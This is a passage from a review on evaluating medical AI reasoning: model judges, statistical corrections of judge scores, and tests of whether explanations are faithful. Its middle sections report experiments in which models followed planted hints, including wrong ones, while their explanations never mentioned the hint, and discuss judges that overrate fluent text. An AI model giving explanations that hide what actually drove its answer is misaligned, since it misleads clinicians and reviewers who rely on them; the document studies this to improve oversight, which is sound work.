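GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both Basu's health-record study and *CLExEval*, so the difference between the results can't come only from the choice of model. In Basu's study, it compared an answer with a reference. In *CLExEval*, it was given the correct diagnosis but no reference for what a good discussion of alternatives should contain, and it failed almost completely at judging those discussions. In MedThink-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's scores also tracked expert scores far better when it was given the experts' reasoning steps.

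Newer judges would probably catch more of *CLExEval*'s failures. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the other three judges have only 8 billion parameters each. In MedQADE, the smallest judges performed worst. But Ajmal M. and colleagues did not test a current large model as a judge, so how much better one would do is unknown.

A high kappa gives little assurance that a judge catches serious errors, because such errors are rare. In Med Evidence Bench, critical errors made up about 17 of the 1,296 verdicts. If the judge had never reported a critical error but had kept all its other verdicts, its overall kappa would have fallen only from 0.86 to about 0.84, still higher than the physicians' 0.81.

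High agreement on whole outputs can also hide dangerous errors. If 2% of outputs are dangerous and a language-model judge passes half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it agrees with clinicians about 98% of the time but still passes ten dangerous outputs in every thousand it reviews.

A team that wants a judge to screen for serious errors needs to test it separately on outputs that clinicians have already found to be seriously wrong, mixed with sound ones so that the judge can't pass by flagging everything. The team should report the share of seriously wrong outputs the judge catches and the share of sound outputs it flags, and give the same test to clinicians who haven't seen the outputs. Supporting a claim that the judge catches at least 90% of serious errors takes 29 seriously wrong outputs if it catches every one, because a judge that caught exactly 90% would have only about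 a 5% chance of catching all 29. If it misses any, the team needs more. If 2% of outputs are seriously wrong, finding 29 at random would mean reading about 1,450, so most teams will have to plant errors or search for them deliberately.

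## What reviewers cannot tell from reading an explanation

Clinicians and model judges see the case, the explanation and the answer, but not what led the model to that answer.

Suppose two models explain, in identical words, that the stroke patient developed pneumonia a week after admission, so he probably caught it in hospital, where *S. aureus* is the most likely cause. The first model used the timing, and would have named a different microbe if he had fallen ill at home. The second had memorised the question and its answer during training, and would have answered *S. aureus* whatever the timing. Only the first model's explanation is faithful, but the texts are the same, so a reviewer has no reason to score them differently.

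If different causes could lead a model to the same answer and the same explanation, a reviewer can't tell from the explanation which cause produced the answer. Expertise doesn't help, and neither does agreement among reviewers, since they all read the same text.

Reading can still expose some unfaithful explanations. If the reasoning in a trace supports *S. aureus* throughout but the model answers *S. pneumoniae*, the stated steps probably didn't determine the answer. The text could also become useful evidence if researchers showed, by some method other than reading, that explanations of its kind are usually faithful. Jiang and colleagues call faithfulness the clearest gap in existing rubrics for clinical reasoning.

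### Testing an explanation by changing the input

To find out what an answer depends on, a team can change something, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. This works on commercial models too, because it needs no access to their internals.

| What the team does | Sign of an unfaithful explanation | What else could produce that sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a hint | The answer follows the cue, and the explanation doesn't mention it | The model treats "explain" as a request to justify the answer |
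| Removes a finding that the explanation cites | The answer stays the same | Other findings point to the same answer |
| Alters a written step and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model works out the answer again from the question |

The first test gives the clearest results because when an answer changes to match an added hint, the hint is almost certainly the cause, and anyone can check whether the explanation mentions it. In the other two tests, the suspicious result is no change, which can happen for innocent reasons.

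### Three experiments on commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the first experiment, each model answered in up to five steps and attached an exact quotation from the question to each step. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again, which removed the evidence behind a step rather than the step itself.

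| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Right answers lost, per 100 questions | 4.6 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Wrong answers corrected, per 100 questions | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

About nine in ten removals did not change the model's answer, and the researchers took this as a sign that models often justify their answers after the fact. This is weak evidence, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still reported that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so a model that relied on the infections could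 have given the same answer.

Removing evidence turned right answers wrong roughly two to five times as often as it turned wrong answers right. The last two rows of the table show these results, calculated from the published rates. The paper instead concludes that removals helped more often than they hurt, because it compares the share of wrong answers that became right (14% to 31%) with the share of right answers that became wrong (5% to 11%). That comparison doesn't account for the models having far more right answers than wrong ones before the removals.

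The second experiment tested whether a pattern in the prompt could influence the models' answers. The test question followed three sample questions, all with B as the correct answer. When the correct answer to the test question was not B, the models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned the position of an answer. The paper concludes that position had minimal influence.

Gemini's results don't fit that conclusion well. On the same 100 questions, it scored 80% when the right answer was B and 97% when it was another option. The experiment measured only attraction to B, but Gemini may have avoided B after seeing it three times in a row. If so, its explanations left out a real influence.

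In the third experiment, the researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the option in the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

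In the study's best evidence, ChatGPT-5 changed its answer on 72 of 100 questions after a wrong hint, and none of its explanations mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it followed the hint just as often when it mentioned it as when it didn't. These counts come from an automatic search for set phrases, which may have missed subtle references to the hint.

A reader who saw only the explanation would have been misled about what determined the answer, although it isn't surprising that a model trained to follow instructions accepts a hint. The explanations were also only two to four sentences long and written on request, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models considered the hint in any reasoning they did beforehand.

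The correct hints matter even more for expert review. They raised accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, and no explanation mentioned them. A clinician would have a fair chance of noticing the flaw in an argument for a wrong option. But when a hint moves the model to the right answer, the explanation may be medically faultless, and a reviewer could not tell from it that the hint was the reason for the answer.

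### Other tests and a missing control

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six models and 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing one from the question changed the answer 23% of the time. The rate was 40% for wrong answers and 21% for right ones. Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models can reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

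A simpler explanation is that models are less certain of their wrong answers, so almost any change can alter those answers. When the team asked each question ten times without changing it, the least accurate model, OpenBioLLM-8B, gave the same answer in 73% of runs on average. Two runs would therefore give different answers at least 27% of the time, and removing a concept changed this model's answer 28% of the time. If the removal test used the same settings, chance could account for the whole result. Teams need to measure how often an answer changes when they repeat the same question, and neither study subtracts that rate.

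In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut, deleted, reordered or altered steps in explanations from 14 models, then let each model continue to an answer. For 11 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the models also answered without writing any steps, and the typical one was about as accurate as when it wrote them.

Together these results are fairly good evidence that the written steps did not determine the answers to these questions. But the questions were multiple-choice, and most of the models were small. A model does not have to rely on written steps when it can answer without them, but it may need them for a long calculation or a case that develops over several visits.

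Xu and colleagues also changed facts in the questions. In one, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still explained the acute form. A reviewer could catch this mistake by comparing the explanation with the question, so these tests also detect misreadings that reviewers can see.

### How physicians and laypeople rated the answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* then compared the blinded ratings that the five physicians and the ten laypeople gave the 90 answers to Reddit questions described earlier.

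| Rated by | Quality, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians | Appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians | Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
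| Laypeople | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople | Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The physicians saw a clear difference in accuracy among the three models, but laypeople trusted them almost equally. Even the physicians found the answers about equally logical, which suggests that how logical an answer seems is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The study also correlated laypeople's average ratings with physicians' across each model's 30 answers. Laypeople tended to trust answers from ChatGPT and Gemini more when physicians rated them as more logically consistent (correlations of 0.50 and 0.45). Their trust rose with physicians' accuracy ratings only for Gemini (0.47, compared with 0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Claude). Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate (−0.37).

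These correlations are imprecise. The panel ICC was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople, so the correlation would be only about 0.5 even if the two groups' underlying opinions matched perfectly. The 0.47 for Gemini is therefore close to the maximum. However, eight of the 45 correlations the study calculated looked significant, and about two would by chance alone.

The paper describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the ratings measure the quality of the answers. Nobody tested whether the reasoning in these answers reflected what determined the model's conclusions. To find out whether clinicians can detect unfaithful explanations, a team could collect explanations of correct answers, some written with a hidden hint and some without, and ask clinicians to tell them apart.

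### Whom fluent text misleads

Laypeople seem to trust well-written text even when it is inaccurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), participants found AI answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy as easy to understand as the accurate ones (4.56 and 4.53 out of 5). They also rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid as doctors' answers.

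Physicians can be misled too, though the evidence is less direct. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians an AI system that cited sources. Physicians who were initially right and then saw a wrong AI answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The citations may have persuaded them, or physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

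Neither study isolates the effect of fluency, which would require comparing two versions of the same medical content, one polished and one clumsy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors defer more to AI, but found no study that tested this directly. The Columbia dermatology experiment described earlier comes close. In it, persuasive explanations raised laypeople's trust in both right and wrong advice.

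Whether model judges overrate fluent text is a separate question. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, a model judge scored all eight models higher than physicians did. For example, it gave GPT-5-Mini 80 out of 100, while the physicians gave it 58. The paper attributes the gap to fluent, confident writing but didn't test this, and the judge may just be lenient. Either explanation could also account for the results of *CLExEval*, where judges passed thin reasoning behind wrong diagnoses.

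Both papers use human ratings as the standard, so they can't show that people are misled. If anything, they suggest that clinicians notice problems that model judges miss. But *Artificial Authority* describes a GPT-4o judge that caught wrongly included medications that human reviewers had overlooked.

### Faults that a better review can correct

Knowing the right answer makes it harder to judge the reasoning fairly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in written cases that differed only in a final sentence about the outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight* tested 191 clinicians and found a similar effect in three of four cases. Both studies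 looked at patient outcomes, but an answer key probably has a similar effect, which the two-stage scoring described earlier avoids.

Reviewers outside their specialty are probably easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. These doctors were making diagnoses, not scoring explanations, but both tasks require them to recognise bad advice. Assigning reviewers cases in their own specialty should help, though even very experienced radiologists were often misled.

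Long traces may wear reviewers out. According to *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, one model's answers to 40 cases can fill 400 to 500 pages. This is not evidence that so much reading worsens judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. Long traces are usually hard to check. A team could measure fatigue by showing some traces both early and late in the review, and should shuffle the order so that tired reviewers don't see mostly one model's traces.

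Some providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning models in 2024. The blood cancer study described earlier couldn't score the reasoning of 15 models because their full traces weren't available. A summary can leave out a contradiction or an abandoned diagnosis that reviewers would otherwise criticise. Providers could fix this by giving evaluators the full traces.

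All four faults have at least a partial remedy, but these remedies would not let reviewers judge faithfulness. A rested specialist who saw the full trace and no answer key would still have only text to read, and could not distinguish the two models in the pneumonia example.

### Why the content is still worth reviewing

An unfaithful explanation can still be medically sound. If a hint led a model to *S. aureus*, but its explanation correctly cites the timing, the X-ray and the usual causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia, a clinician can check each of those claims against the patient's notes. If the claims hold, they support the diagnosis, however the model reached it. Xu and colleagues distinguish explanations that misdescribe the cause of an answer from those that merely don't cause it, which may still help a reader check the answer.

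The best evidence that explanations help comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

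The results only partly support the paper's claim that the explanations helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations, and 25% to 31% of the time with the brief output. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it slightly more often if the explanation was wrong (94%) than if it was right (91%), so they may not have checked the steps closely. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases against 75%). Step-by-step explanations still did better in one analysis that adjusted for this, but they had no significant advantage in another that was limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

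Explanations are useful to a clinician who checks them, and expert review can measure whether they are worth checking, but it can't predict how the model will behave when the usual clues are missing. The model that memorised the pneumonia question would pass review on that case, and might give the same answer for a patient who fell ill at home. A team can look for this by running each reviewed case again with a decisive fact changed, such as the date of admission. Clinicians need to decide beforehand whether the change should alter the answer, but a script can rerun the cases and compare the answers.

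## Combining a small expert sample with automated scores

Suppose a language-model judge has scored 2,000 reasoning traces as pass or fail, and clinicians have time to read about a hundred of them. The clinicians could ignore the judge's scores and report the pass rate among the traces they read. They could also use their time to write the judge's rubric, check its scores, or correct its count of passes.

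### Building, auditing and correcting

Clinicians can prevent some of a judge's errors by helping to write its instructions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge will flag legitimate medical inferences if its prompt defines every claim missing from the source as a hallucination. For example, the notes on the stroke patient may not contain the words "hospital-acquired pneumonia", but a doctor would infer it from the dates.

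Researchers can also use expert scores to train an automated judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a small judge whose agreement with physicians on a diagnostic task rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 physician-scored responses from only two cases.

An audit compares expert verdicts with the automated judge's verdicts on the same outputs to find how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. A correction uses that comparison to adjust the judge's total. Neither can use outputs that the team used to write the rubric or train the judge, because the judge is already fitted to them.

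A sensible order of work is:

1. Clinicians draft the rubric, try it on a pilot of perhaps 20 to 30 outputs from outside the main set, and rewrite any criteria they interpret differently.
2. The team gives the judge the same rubric, compares its pilot verdicts with the clinicians', and then fixes the judge's version and prompt.
3. The judge scores every output in the main set.
4. The team draws a random sample from that set, and clinicians score it without seeing the judge's verdicts.
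5. The team calculates the judge's error rates and the corrected total.
6. The team repeats the audit when the model or the judge changes.

If the team rewords the judge's prompt after seeing the results of step 4, the sample becomes a second pilot, and the team needs a new sample.

### The difference estimator

For any output, the expert's verdict equals the judge's verdict plus the difference between the two. The same is true of averages over all the outputs:

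average expert verdict = average judge verdict + average (expert − judge)

The team knows the average judge verdict exactly, because the judge has scored everything. It doesn't know the average difference, but a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it:

corrected rate = judge's average over all outputs + average (expert − judge) on the reviewed sample

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it requires the reviewed outputs to be a random sample of the ones the team wants to describe. It works for scores from 1 to 5 as well as for yes/no verdicts.

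Suppose the judge passes 85% of the 2,000 traces, and clinicians review a random 100:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 71 | 14 | 85 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the difference is −1 for 14 traces, +1 for 4 and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.10, so the corrected pass rate is 85% − 10%, or 75%. With n reviewed outputs and N outputs in total, its standard error is:

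√(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N) = √(0.17/100 + 0.1275/2,000) = 0.042

That is 4.2 percentage points, for a 95% interval of about 67% to 83%. (The formula treats the reviewed traces as separate from the 2,000, but allowing for the overlap changes the result by less than 0.1 points.)

The clinicians' 100 verdicts alone also give 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 points. The judge's 2,000 verdicts therefore added about as much precision as six more expert readings would.

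A better judge would reduce the standard error further. If it had made 10 false passes and no false failures, the correction would still be 10 points, but the standard error would be 3.1 points. Experts working alone would need to read about 195 traces to match that. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, so the gain in precision depends on how much the differences between the judge's and experts' verdicts vary from one trace to the next. With 15 false passes and 5 false failures, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 4.4 points, making it less precise than the rate from the experts alone.

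*PPI++* (2023) offers a way to avoid that outcome by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. For the table above, the best value is about 0.54, which lowers the standard error from 4.2 to 3.9 points.

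Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. Giving the judge reference steps may avoid this limit, because its task is then easier than the model's, but physicians have to write those steps.

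### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older correction for yes/no verdicts comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Med-HEAL* (2026) compares GPT-4o with three medical students, then applies the correction to GPT-4o's verdicts on answers about hospital records.

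The correction uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of outputs passed by experts that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of outputs failed by experts that the judge also fails. If θ (theta) is the pass rate experts would give, then:

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

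In the example, sensitivity is 71/75, or 0.947, and specificity is 11/25, or 0.44. The corrected rate is 0.29/0.387, or 75% again. But the standard error is 8.4 points, about twice what it would be using the expert ratings alone, because specificity is estimated from only 25 traces and dividing by 0.387 magnifies any error in that estimate.

| Method | Standard error, 14 false passes and 4 false failures | Standard error, 10 false passes only |
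|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Difference estimator | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| PPI++ | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.4 | 4.3 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large random samples, the difference estimator is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. In their tests on people's preferences between chatbots, with 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

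### When the model or the judge changes

Rogan–Gladen can still work when the pass rate changes. Suppose experts would pass only 60% of a second model's traces, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge would pass 79%. Rogan–Gladen corrects this to 60%, whereas subtracting the first model's 10 points would give 69%. A team could therefore reuse its expert labels for the second model, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer this method.

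The saving depends on the judge having the same error rates for both models, which may not be the case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

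| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The shared correction made a wrong ranking look even more certain. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, so even separate labels did not fully correct for such a poor judge. A team has to label some outputs from each model to find out whether the error rates are stable, which offsets part of the saving from reusing the correction.

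*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, uses error rates from comparisons involving AI-written reviews to correct comparisons between human-written ones. It assumes that the same error rates apply to both, and openly calls this assumption plausible but untested.

Changing the judge takes less work because the expert labels remain valid. The team only has to run the new judge on the same reviewed outputs and recalculate the correction. Rewording the judge's prompt also counts as changing the judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in the judge's prompt. Too many "yes" examples inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one non-medical test.

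### Oversampling suspected failures

A team that wants more examples of dangerous errors can stratify its sample, as described earlier, and read a larger share of the traces it already suspects. Suppose an automatic check flags 200 of the 2,000 traces. Clinicians read a random 50 of the flagged traces and a random 50 of the other 1,800. They find 15 dangerous errors in the flagged sample and none in the other.

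The raw rate of 15% needs reweighting because the clinicians read 50 of the 200 flagged traces and 50 of the 1,800 unflagged ones. Each flagged trace they read represents 4 traces, and each unflagged one represents 36. The weighted estimate is (15 × 4 + 0 × 36) / 2,000, or 3%.

Because each unflagged trace carries a large weight, a single dangerous error among the 50 read would have raised the estimate from 3% to 4.8%. Even with no such errors, the bound given earlier for 50 clean readings allows an error rate of up to 5.8% among all unflagged traces, or about 100 undetected errors. The team should therefore not spend nearly all its reading time on flagged traces.

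The difference estimator can use the same weights:

corrected rate = judge's average + (1/N) × sum of (expert − judge) / chance of selection

Hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate a corrected rate because their chances of selection are unknown. Many outputs had no chance of being selected, and weighting the chosen cases can't make them representative of those outputs.

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), clinicians assessed a set of 46 answers that the main judge had called unsafe and a second judge had called safe. They agreed with the second judge on all 46. This is good evidence that the main judge flags too many answers, but it can't show how many unsafe answers that judge misses.

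For another set, the team chose 72 answers from cases with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. It chose them without using the judge's verdicts, so the sample could include unsafe answers that the judge had missed. The judge flagged all six answers that most clinicians called unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. With only six unsafe answers, the true detection rate could be as low as 61%, and it might differ for ordinary prompts.

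*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) envisions experts focusing more on cases where their judgment is most useful. That is a good way to find and fix errors, but a team that stops reviewing a random sample of outputs can no longer correct its overall automated score.

### Errors in the expert labels

All of these methods treat the expert verdict as the truth. Suppose 30% of the traces contain a serious flaw, and clinicians overlook one flawed trace in six. They will pass 75% of traces, so the correction will move the judge's estimate from 85% to 75%, although the true rate is 70%. More readings by the same clinicians would narrow the interval around 75% without moving it closer to 70%.

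The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of experts. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* suggests that different graders can struggle to reproduce the results of very small physician panels, even with a published rubric. A team can check how much the choice matters by having a second panel score part of the sample and calculating a corrected rate from each panel's labels. If one panel's labels give 75% and the other's give 68%, the team should report both.

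### Two working designs

*MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese testing platform with over 700,000 medical tasks. Clinicians write the key points and rubrics for open-ended tasks, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores the answers. For a random sample of about 20% of items, several experts from a panel of 1,000 licensed medical professionals also scored each answer, using the same five-point rubric as the model. Cohen's kappa between the experts' combined scores and the model's exceeded 0.82 on key tasks.

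The random 20% sample is suitable for correcting the judge's scores because it pairs expert and judge scores for the same answers. The team could calculate the average difference between the two for each model and adjust that model's score accordingly. However, the paper's account of the human evaluation reports only agreement, and a kappa doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. Agreement on "key tasks" is also weak evidence of agreement on the others. A smaller project would need to sample more than 20% to get the same precision, because precision depends mainly on how many outputs experts read, and a fifth of 200 outputs is only 40.

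Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller audit in *MedCTA*, which tests whether models can use tools such as text extraction and web search to answer questions about medical images and reports. A clinician scored 144 outputs, from four models on 36 of the 107 tasks, for sound reasoning, use of evidence and completeness. The average score was 28.5 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 37.9. This is fairly good evidence that the models reasoned poorly on those tasks, though it depends on one clinician's standards.

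The audit is much weaker evidence about the judge. The clinician's and the judge's average scores correlated at 0.62, but with only four models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.84 to 0.99. The judge reversed the clinician's order for the top two models and for the bottom two. It also scored all four models lower than the clinician did, by 13.5 points on average.

Adding 13.5 points to every model's score would not be a valid correction, because the gap varied from about 8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 21 for GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may also come from the choice of tasks, since the judge's averages cover all 107 tasks and the clinician's cover 36. Ashraf and colleagues did not have the judge's scores for the individual outputs in the audit. With those scores, they could compare the judge and the clinician on the same outputs and calculate the average difference for each model. If the 36 tasks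 were chosen at random, the team could then use those differences to correct the totals for these four models.
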